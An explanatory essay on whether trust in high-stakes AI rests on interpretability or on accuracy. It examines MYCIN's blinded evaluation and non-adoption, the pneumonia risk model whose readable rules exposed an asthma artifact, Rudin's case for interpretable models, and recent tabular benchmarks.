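# Interpretability or accuracy: which one trust in high-stakes AI depends on

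## Opacity, error, trust and adoption

Artificial intelligence systems now give advice in hospitals, schools and other places where a mistake can do lasting harm, and people disagree about what would justify relying on them. Some think nobody can trust a system without seeing how it reaches its answers, while others think a good enough record will do. Suppose an emergency doctor has examined a man with chest pain and is about to send him home, since his heart tracing looks normal and his first blood test is clear. A program on the ward computer then puts his risk of a heart attack in the next month at 22 percent, which is high, without showing why.

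A doctor who wants reasons will object that the program's number could reflect something real in the patient's records or a quirk of the data the program learned from, and that nobody at the bedside can tell which. Another doctor, who wants a track record, will ask how often the program has been right about similar patients, and will keep the patient overnight if it has been right more often than the department's own doctors.

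Doctors disagree about whether they need an explanation to trust an AI system, and sometimes a single doctor sees both sides. In *Building a house without foundations?*, an interview study on AI in intensive care across 24 countries, one physician was comfortable with an unexplained system if evidence showed that it worked, but admitted to a bias towards AI and thought explanations were probably important. Another participant, from anaesthesia, said "We just get a number" of the monitors they already use, which run on patented algorithms.

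### Open and opaque systems

A system is opaque, or a black box, when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. It can be opaque even when nothing about it is secret. Many current systems are neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers called parameters. Engineers can print out every parameter. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) point out in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* that even the most complex program has a complete description, but that it can be too unwieldy for any human to understand.

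*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* distinguishes two kinds of opacity, using terms from the researcher Anders Søgaard. Under training opacity, experts cannot explain how the training data produced the parameters. Under inference opacity, they cannot explain why a given input led to a given output, which is the problem for the doctor with the chest-pain patient. A system can also be opaque simply because a company conceals its method or the user lacks the training to follow it. The maker of an anaesthesia monitor could remove that kind of opacity by explaining the algorithm, but publishing a network with billions of parameters does not make it understandable.

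An interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to read directly how each input changes the output. A score sheet that gives two points for age over 65, one for smoking and three for an abnormal heart tracing is a model of this kind. Anyone holding the sheet can redo the sum and see which entry to dispute. (Whether such simplicity costs accuracy is itself in dispute.)

Opaque models often come with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the output. It may be a heat map that colours part of an X-ray, or a chatbot's paragraph of reasons. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the process that produced the output, and a clear, plausible explanation can be very unfaithful. TechTarget's *Navigating the black box AI debate in healthcare* reports a warning that researchers published in the *Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that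 the explanation adds a second possible source of error, and that readers tend to assume the model used whatever feature they would have used.

### Counting errors

Accuracy is how often a system is right on the cases people use it for, and the error rate is how often it is wrong. Accuracy alone can mislead. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that declares everybody healthy is 99 percent accurate but finds none of the sick patients. Medical studies therefore often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

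| Patient | Model's risk score | Has the disease |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 0.6 | no |
| C | 0.4 | yes |
| D | 0.3 | no |
| E | 0.1 | no |

Two patients, A and C, are ill and three, B, D and E, are well, which makes six pairs of one ill and one well patient. The model ranks A above B, D and E, and ranks C above D and E but below B. It orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

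The AUC does not reflect where the hospital sets the alarm. If the threshold is 0.5, A and B trigger the alarm, C goes home ill, and the program classifies three in five patients correctly. At 0.35, it catches both ill patients, raises one false alarm, and classifies four in five correctly. The AUC is 0.83 in both cases, so a program with a respectable published AUC can still serve a ward badly if its threshold is poorly chosen.

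The source of the patients behind an accuracy figure also matters. External validation means testing a model on patients or pupils from places other than those that supplied the data used to build it. Blackman and Veerapen quote an example of why this should be required. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting left many of the images ungradable.

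### Trust, reliance and adoption

Researchers who study automation treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) follows Lee and See in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. A doctor who admits the man with chest pain because of the program relies on it, whether or not the doctor trusts it.

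Trust and reliance can easily differ. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may distrust a system but still have to rely on it. They add that reliance is appropriate only when people follow the good advice and reject the bad. Adoption is broader and means the routine use of a system by an institution or by individuals.

Trust can also be warranted or unwarranted. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call it warranted when the system's real ability causes it. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring trust again. Trust based on an attractive interface will not change. They also describe two ways to earn warranted trust, comparing them to how a doctor may gain trust by citing respectable studies for a diagnosis or by having a long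 history of correct diagnoses. The dispute over the chest-pain program is about whether a long history is enough by itself. On their account it can be, provided future cases resemble past ones. They add that seeing a model's reasoning, however simple the model, does not help a reader who has no idea what good reasoning on the task looks like, a limit that advocates of openness sometimes overlook.

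### Four meanings of "prerequisite for trust"

The European Union's ethics guidelines, quoted in *Designing for Complementarity* (2024), describe transparency and explainability as "crucial for building and maintaining users' trust". Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, collects similar statements from Google and from NIST, the American standards agency. Such statements are hard to test because they combine several claims. Hatherley (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, separates the worry that doctors and patients cannot trust black boxes from the worries that they will not and that they ought not to. A fourth, separate claim concerns the law.

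The claim that people will not trust a system without explanations is a prediction about behaviour. The best evidence for it would be an experiment in which people refuse an accurate opaque system but accept the same system, with the same error rate, once it comes with an explanation. Free and informed use of unexplained systems is evidence against it, as is an experiment in which the explanation changes nothing. Interviews are weaker evidence because people do not always do what they say they will. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) applies the prediction to a chain in which the patient trusts the doctor and the doctor has to trust the machine, so the machine's opacity weakens the patient's confidence. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* calls the black box a core obstacle to clinical use, but grants in the same passage that explanations may raise, lower or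 not affect clinicians' trust. If that is right, the prediction is at best true of some explanations and some clinicians.

A poll cannot show that people *ought* not to trust an opaque system, because people can be wrong about what to trust. But the claim is partly factual. It would gain support if patients did better when their doctors used interpretable models, even slightly less accurate ones, and Hatherley thinks this may well happen. The philosopher Alex John London, whom *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes at length, expects patients to do worse, which would weaken the claim. London argues that medicine often proceeds without knowing why a treatment works, and that patients are harmed when doctors put explanation above careful testing.

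*"Just" accuracy?* argues that when a hospital must allocate scarce treatment, fairness requires AI to be explainable as well as accurate. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether medicine needs explainable AI and found no consensus and no trend towards one.

Statutes and court rulings in each jurisdiction determine whether opaque systems are legal, so a legislature could ban a black box that every doctor trusts. The answer may also depend on whether the system or a person makes the decision. Blackman and Veerapen conclude that European fundamental rights rule out opaque programs that make clinical decisions on their own, but they do not extend this conclusion to opaque programs that advise a clinician.

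The last claim is that nobody can establish that a system is accurate without seeing inside it. Shen argues almost the opposite, that being able to run a program at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that seeing its inner workings is neither. A program always gives the same output for the same input (including any random numbers it uses), so a person who can run it freely can collect as much evidence about its behaviour as they like. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines on this basis. The argument is strongest where testers have plenty of cases from the population the system will serve and can state exactly what counts as success. Elsewhere they have to infer how the system will behave, and Shen concedes that interpretability can then help, because it may need far less data and works better when requirements are not fully specified.

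Jacovi and colleagues describe a case where an explanation can reveal something that overall accuracy does not. Two credit-scoring models are each right half the time, but one guesses at random while the other does well on some groups of applicants and badly on the rest. An explanation that reveals this pattern helps a loan officer judge when to rely on the second model. Testing each group separately would reveal it too, but only if someone thought to divide the applicants that way. Evidence for this claim would therefore be a dangerous fault that ordinary testing missed and inspection found. An opaque system whose measured error rate holds up across many hospitals is evidence against it.

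A person can accept some of the four claims and reject others. For example, someone can consistently believe that people will happily trust black boxes but should not, which is a rather worrying combination.

### A grid for the cases

Classifying real systems as open or opaque, accurate or error-prone, and adopted or not gives a rough test of the two camps' views. In its strict form, the case for openness is that people will not adopt any opaque system, though they may also reject some open ones. The case for accuracy is that people adopt a system once it is accurate enough, and not before.

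| System | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Open and accurate | fits both views | counts against accuracy |
| Open and error-prone | counts against accuracy | fits both views |
| Opaque and accurate | counts against openness | counts against accuracy |
| Opaque and error-prone | counts against both views | fits both views |

Accurate black boxes are the most informative cases, because the two views lead to opposite predictions about them. The grid is crude because openness and accuracy both come in degrees, and a handful of cases can refute a "never" without showing how often anything happens. "Accurate enough" also needs a standard that doesn't depend on whether the system was adopted. Otherwise every unused system would count as not accurate enough, and no case could count against the accuracy view. A fair standard is the accuracy of whatever the system would replace, such as a doctor's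 judgement or a teacher's mark, measured on cases from the place where the system would be used.

The adoption column needs the most care, because people take up systems for reasons unrelated to trust or merit, such as price and convenience. In *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the American health-policy research organisation KFF, 65 percent of those who had consulted AI about their health gave quick information or support as a major reason. Being unable to afford to see a professional was a major reason for 19 percent of users, and for 32 percent of those with incomes under $40,000. Their use of a chatbot does not show that they judged it better than a doctor.

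Many people use AI without being confident in it. In a later KFF poll (2026), 69 percent of people who use AI for health information at least monthly felt able to tell its true statements from its false ones, so roughly three in ten use it without that confidence. Programmers behave similarly, though they are better placed than most to check the output. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84 percent of the developers in a large 2025 survey used AI tools or planned to, while 46 percent distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33 percent trusted it.

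Employees may have no say at all. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) follows a nurse called Susan, who spends a week failing to find anyone on staff able to override the hospital's AI scheduling system, and works a shift she had asked not to work. Susan is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story illustrates how compulsion works but not how common it is. The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) reports complaints from real call-centre nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, that workplace surveillance tools and AI put speed and cost savings ahead of quality and safety. Both employers would count as adopters on the grid.

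Failure to adopt a system does not always mean distrust, either. A hospital may reject a program that its doctors trust if the program is too expensive or does not connect to the patient records. Adoption is strongest as evidence of trust when users could have refused the system, had an alternative, and kept using it after seeing it make mistakes.

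## MYCIN, an expert system that explained itself and was not used

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics. It was an expert system, a program whose knowledge consisted mainly of rules supplied by specialists, and a doctor could ask to see the rules behind its questions and conclusions. In a blinded test, outside experts approved of its prescriptions about as often as those of Stanford's best specialists. Yet no hospital ever used it routinely, which suggests that openness and accuracy, even together, do not necessarily lead to adoption.

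### Rules with numbers attached

Doctors treating a severe infection often have to choose a drug before the laboratory has identified the organism. Early clues include whether the bacteria are rods or spheres and how they react to a dye called the Gram stain. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, describes how MYCIN used such clues. One of its rules, RULE037, applies when the organism's identity is not yet certain, its Gram stain is negative, and it is rod-shaped and aerobic (it grows in oxygen). In that case, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

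The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number that runs from −1 for a disproved conclusion to +1 for an established one. A value of 0 means that there is no evidence or that the evidence for and against is balanced. The specialist who contributed the rule chose its certainty factor, and the facts about the patient had certainty factors too. A doctor who was only fairly sure of an answer could type a whole number up to 10 after it, which the program divided by ten. Shortliffe preferred whole numbers partly because users were less likely to mistake them for probabilities.

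Suppose the Gram stain is definitely negative (1.0), and the organism is probably a rod (0.8) and, less certainly, aerobic (0.6). The remaining condition, that the identity is uncertain, is true and counts as 1. The program takes the lowest of these numbers, 0.6, as its certainty that all the conditions hold. It then multiplies this by the rule's own certainty, 0.8, which gives 0.48 for Enterobacteriaceae. If any condition had scored 0.2 or less, the rule would not have applied.

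When a second rule supports the same conclusion, the program combines the two certainties, X and Y, as X + Y(1 − X). A second rule with a certainty of 0.5 would raise 0.48 to 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. Each supporting rule closes part of the remaining gap to 1, so the total never exceeds 1.

MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978, and nobody had to arrange them in a fixed order. The program started with one goal, deciding whether the patient had an infection that needed treatment, and searched for rules that could settle it. It then searched for rules that could settle the conditions of those rules, and so on. It prompted the doctor when it needed a laboratory result or had no rule that could supply the answer.

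Once it had a list of likely organisms, the program looked up how often each drug worked against them in Stanford's laboratory. Against *Pseudomonas*, for example, gentamicin scored 0.96 and carbenicillin 0.65. It then ruled out drugs unsafe for the patient and tried to cover all the likely organisms with as few drugs as possible.

### WHY and HOW

Nearly every question MYCIN asked came from a rule, so the program could justify a question by displaying the rule. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a session in which the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program displays a later version of RULE037 in English. It lists what the program has already established, including the negative Gram stain and the rod shape, and then the condition still in doubt. Under this rule, if the infection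 also did not start in hospital, the organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. When the doctor types WHY again, the program displays the next rule in the chain, which uses the organism's family to work out its identity.

The HOW command traced a fact back to its origin. When the doctor asked how the program had determined that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, it cited another rule, RULE027, with a certainty of 0.8. For the Gram stain, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered.

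These explanations were faithful because they came from a record of the rules the program had applied. A doctor who disagreed with the advice could find the exact condition or number to dispute. But the explanations went no deeper than the rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) describes discovering this when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but the rule did not include this reason, so no command could retrieve it. The order of the questions often had no medical reason either, because it depended on the order in which people had entered the rules.

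Clancey also found that physicians, like MYCIN, often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. A specialist who already knew how tetracycline affects teeth needed only a reminder of the rule, but a student needed to know the reason for it.

### The blinded test

The team had already evaluated MYCIN twice, and each time experts approved of about 75 percent of its advice. *The Problem of Evaluation* gives two reasons the figure was hard to interpret. The experts knew they were judging a computer and seemed to hold it to a stricter standard, and nobody knew what score a human specialist would get.

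*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's meningitis rules chose ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford then prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The study also included the treatment each patient's own doctors had given. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved. A prescription counted as acceptable if it matched the evaluator's own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

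| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases with a treatable infection left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Patients' own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
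| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored 65 percent, while the five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 percent. Both scores were low because the cases were hard and experts disagree about how to treat such patients. In each of the three cases where MYCIN did not get approval from most evaluators, it had recommended penicillin alone, and those who objected mostly wanted two drugs.

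MYCIN came first, but it led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, on only ten cases, which is enough to call it comparable to the specialists but not better. The comparison with the patients' own doctors is perhaps more interesting, because both MYCIN and the doctors covered every treatable infection, but the doctors gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. One drug or none would have been enough in six of those eight.

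The test also left out the hardest part of a real consultation, because somebody had already examined each patient and written up the findings. The study therefore could not show how well the program would do with a hurried doctor at the keyboard. Still, MYCIN did at least as well as the doctors it would have advised, on cases from their own hospital, so it belongs among the open and accurate systems.

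### What 146 physicians asked for

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in code, and the team later realised that an English version would help doctors. The builders came to believe that doctors had rejected earlier, statistical programs largely because they could not explain themselves. They admit in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that this was intuition. Proving it would have required controlled studies in a clinic, and in 1980 they tried a questionnaire instead.

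*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports how strongly 146 physicians agreed with 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The ability to explain its decisions came first, with an average of 1.42, and being portable and available at any time came second, with 1.14. Never making an error in planning treatment came 13th, at −0.25, and never making a wrong diagnosis came 14th, at −0.45. The statement that such programs should become the standard for acceptable medical practice came last.

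The questionnaire does not show that these physicians cared more about explanations than about accuracy. Both accuracy statements contained the word "never", and a physician could think accuracy mattered more than anything else and still disagree with them, since no human colleague is perfect either. None of the statements covered whether a program should be as accurate as a specialist. The physicians also did not have to choose between a more accurate program and one that explained itself, as respondents to some later surveys of clinicians and the public did.

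Teach and Shortliffe thought physicians would accept a program that performed as well as a human expert, provided it could also explain itself and was easy to work with. They also wrote that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however impressive its accuracy. That claim went beyond their data, because none of their questions had described such a program.

The sample was also unusual. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, taught by researchers who were building programs of this kind. The other 61 were the 41 percent who replied to a mailing to Stanford's clinical faculty and affiliated local doctors. According to a footnote, the results cannot be generalised to the whole country with certainty, although according to the paper's later recommendations, there is no reason to expect very different results from a national survey.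 The course may not have distorted the ranking much, because the people who signed up for it expected more good from such programs than the others did but made similar demands of them. But nearly everyone in both groups had ties to the same medical school, so comparing the groups cannot show whether that connection affected the ranking.

### Why no ward used it

The team intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards but, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, never did. It stopped developing the infectious disease rules in 1978, before the results of the blinded test were published.

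*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, written by MYCIN's builders, is mostly about practical obstacles. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other computers at Stanford, but the team lacked the resources to connect the machines. MYCIN ran on a shared research computer, and when that was busy a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. Most physicians were also content with the way they chose antibiotics, despite evidence that they often chose badly, so they had little reason to go to this trouble.

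The rules also needed constant upkeep. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving Stanford, and it was hard to get money to improve a program that already worked well. The builders admit that they had also lost enthusiasm, because they had found weaknesses in MYCIN's design that they preferred to address in a new system. Within five years, a new generation of antibiotics had made much of its advice out of date.

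Later writers mostly agree. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, suggest that MYCIN's isolation from other systems and the work of maintaining its rules may have kept it out of use. *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health* gives legal concerns and the time needed to enter data as reasons. The builders do not list legal concerns among their reasons, and the physicians in the 1981 survey leaned slightly towards thinking that consultation programs would not cause serious legal or ethical problems.

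MYCIN counts against the view that people adopt a system once it is accurate enough, and against the builders' hope that explanations would supply what accurate programs had been missing. Faithful explanations and expert-level accuracy together were not sufficient for adoption. The case doesn't show whether either is necessary. It is also weak evidence about trust, because the builders expected doctors to reject the program and gave up before doctors had the chance.

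As late as 1987, few if any other medical programs were actively advising physicians, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, an article published that year in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

The same Stanford group's next program, ONCOCIN, was a partial exception. It gave advice on chemotherapy, and doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic began using it on a limited scale in May 1981. Like MYCIN, it could justify its recommendations, but the team had designed it around the clinic's routine. Doctors spent five to seven minutes entering the patient's details on a screen that looked like the paper form they would otherwise have filled in by hand. The comparison with MYCIN is imperfect because chemotherapy follows written protocols and the team kept a member of staff on hand to help. But the builders noticed that ONCOCIN became more attractive to doctors as soon as it could print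 a note of the visit, because the doctors no longer had to dictate one.

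## The pneumonia risk model and the case for interpretable models

MYCIN's rules were readable because people had written them. By the 1990s, researchers were training models on patient records instead, and nobody could read some of the most accurate ones. Researchers on an American pneumonia project rejected their best model for that reason, and the episode became one of the main arguments for interpretable models.

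### Why the researchers withheld the network

Doctors treating pneumonia have to decide who needs a hospital bed. Low-risk patients are safer at home, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weakened immune systems. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict each patient's probability of death. The plan was for doctors to admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients.

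Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each fact about the patient a fixed weight and adds them up. Out of every hundred pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the networks would rank nine more correctly. On a second dataset their lead was only about 0.02.

The project also tried a method that learns readable if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but the researchers noticed that one of its rules linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk below that of other pneumonia patients. A program that used this pattern to decide who could go home would have denied asthmatics the care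 that was keeping them alive.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same thing from the same records. They knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, such as deleting the asthma entry and retraining, but they worried about faults they had not thought of. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. So they went ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma was protective, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

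Researchers preparing a clinical trial rejected the neural networks, the most accurate models they had, because they were opaque. This counts against the view that accuracy is enough for adoption, but it is weaker evidence about what doctors on a ward would have done. It is also debatable whether the networks were accurate in the sense that mattered. Their AUC measured how well they predicted deaths among patients who had received the usual care, while doctors needed to know which patients would be in danger without that care.

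### A risk score worked by hand

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the second dataset with a generalized additive model. Like logistic regression, this kind of model adds up a contribution from each feature of the patient, but each contribution can follow a curve instead of a straight line. The curve for age, for example, is flat up to about 50, then climbs, and levels off in the late eighties. The researchers also let some contributions depend on two features at once. They call the result a GA2M, and its formula is:

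g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the patient's probability of death. The function g converts it into log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid of values for a pair of features, which a doctor can view as a heat map. One pair is age and cancer, because cancer raises the risk most in the youngest patients. The pneumonia model has 46 single features and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

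| Model | Readable | AUC on 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | no | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (many decision trees) | no | 0.849 |
| Generalized additive model | yes | 0.854 |
| GA2M | yes | 0.858 |

The 2015 comparison left out the original neural network. The network's advantage of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put it at roughly 0.86, level with the GA2M, so a readable model had matched it on this dataset. Nobody reported whether the GA2M could also match the network on the other dataset, where the network's advantage over logistic regression was much larger.

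Suppose an 82-year-old woman with asthma has pneumonia, and her other features contribute nothing. The baseline is −2.197, which corresponds to a 10 percent risk of death, and her age adds 0.20. This example uses −0.30 for asthma as an illustration, because the published graph for asthma lies below zero but has no value printed on it.

| | As learned | Asthma term removed | Asthma term reversed |
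|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 | −2.197 | −2.197 |
| Age 82 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Asthma | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Total | −2.297 | −1.997 | −1.697 |
| Probability of death | 9.1% | 12.0% | 15.5% |

The last row is calculated as 1/(1 + e^(−total)). Her predicted risk under the original learned model is slightly lower than the average patient's. Removing one term makes her risk higher than average, and reversing it raises the risk further. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so an expert can delete one without biasing the predictions as a whole.

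Deleting the asthma column from the data and retraining would be less tidy, because the terms for correlated features would change and might absorb part of the asthma effect. In the GA2M, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered predicted risk, two patterns the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care, but they wanted to investigate before changing the model. Reading the model gave them a list of suspicious terms, but they still needed medical knowledge to judge which ones were wrong.

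Caruana and colleagues also built a GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was about as accurate as the best opaque model (AUCs of 0.783 and 0.784), but it had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to understand the model as a whole. A doctor can still see which terms contributed most to one patient's score, and unlike a post-hoc explanation, that list comes from the model's own calculation.

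### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, generalized from this kind of experience. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of building black boxes and explaining them afterwards. Her claim is about what people should trust, regardless of what they are willing to use.

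Her objection to post-hoc explanations starts with the argument that an explanation that reproduced a black box perfectly could replace it. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs well while being wrong about how the model produces them. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that includes race can approximate one that uses only age and criminal history.

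The logical point is correct but limited. A doctor usually wants to know why one patient scored high, and a true answer doesn't have to reproduce the whole model. Rudin also concludes that people who cannot trust the explanation cannot trust the black box, but that doesn't follow if independent testing has established how often the black box is wrong.

The argument therefore depends heavily on Rudin's other claim, that black boxes are often unnecessary. She calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though many researchers believe in one. She argues that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on structured data, such as a table with columns for age, blood pressure and previous illnesses.

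One of her examples is CORELS, an algorithm that looks for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set at 0.01, CORELS keeps an extra rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produced three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks get 1 percent of those entries wrong, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

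The comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it seems, because COMPAS is opaque mainly because the company keeps it secret. Rudin notes that its documentation suggests the model would be interpretable if the company published it. A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) later reported that a single decision tree could also match the black boxes.

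### Why a simple model might exist

Rudin explains such results with what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, the existence of many different models that are about equally accurate. Suppose two patients have identical records, and one dies while the other survives. No model using those records can predict both outcomes correctly. When chance plays a large part in the outcomes, even the best model makes many errors, and many different models are nearly as accurate. If there are enough of them, some are probably simple.

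*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) states this argument mathematically and shows that it holds "under suitable assumptions". An important assumption is that simple models can closely approximate the complicated ones. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that, in practice, complicated models tend to fit random noise in the data and then do badly on new cases, so analysts who notice this switch to simpler models anyway.

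The argument does not guarantee that anyone will find the simple model, and the search can take a great deal of computation. It also means that if many readable models are equally accurate, two hospitals could choose different ones and give the same patient different scores for different reasons. Each hospital could follow its own model exactly without knowing which model was closer to the truth about the patient.

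Breiman thought that accuracy generally required complexity. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin suggests that Breiman was thinking only of very simple models, such as linear ones and the decision trees that computers could build in the 1980s. The pneumonia results fit this suggestion. Replacing logistic regression's straight lines with curves raised the AUC by 0.011, while replacing logistic regression with an unreadable random forest raised it by 0.003.

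### How often readability costs accuracy

Large comparisons on tabular data have often supported Rudin. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, 2024) compared seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven common methods on 20 datasets and found "no strict trade-off". In a study of nearly 100 datasets, which its researchers summarise in *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* (INSEAD Knowledge), a simpler model lost no accuracy on almost 70 percent of the datasets but lost some on the rest. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes tests on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models performed better by a limited margin.

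The newest opaque methods have widened the gap. TabArena, a public benchmark, ranks methods on 51 tables of real data. It uses Elo ratings, as chess does, so the difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. A random forest with default settings scores 1,000 by definition (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026). The rankings in Cheng, Gao and colleagues' *TabAbax* (2026) include the explainable boosting machine, a modern version of the GA2M.

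| Method | Readable | Elo rating | Average shortfall from the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | yes | 988 | 33.8% |
| Random forest, tuned | no | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Explainable boosting machine | yes | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | no | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| TabAbax | no | 1,676 | 11.1% |

TabAbax is a tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables that can make predictions about a new table without further training. Its lead over the explainable boosting machine on the usual Elo scale means that it should outperform it on about 92 percent of datasets. Ten other methods scored even higher, and according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), all ten were tabular foundation models or systems that automatically select and tune models. Most of these are newer than the studies that found no strict trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

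But an Elo rating counts a narrow win the same as a large one. The last column of the table shows how much lower the best method's error was, on average across the datasets. If error means the distance between the AUC and 1, reducing it by 20.6 percent raises an AUC of 0.85 to about 0.88. That gain is not negligible, but whether it is worth giving up readability depends on the decision.

These results also count against a stronger claim in Rudin's 2025 article, that neural networks have not made noticeable progress on many noisy problems and cannot. They do not refute it, because an average over 51 tables could hide a group of very noisy ones on which every method performs alike. A hospital could find out whether its own problem is like these by training both kinds of model and comparing them, though it might have to try several interpretable ones. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*,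 Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking among them for yes-or-no predictions.

Rudin has proposed a rule that would ban black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require anyone introducing a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. The milder rule looks better suited to the newer evidence, because it would show buyers how much accuracy they gain from a black box and let them decide whether that justifies using a model that is harder to understand.

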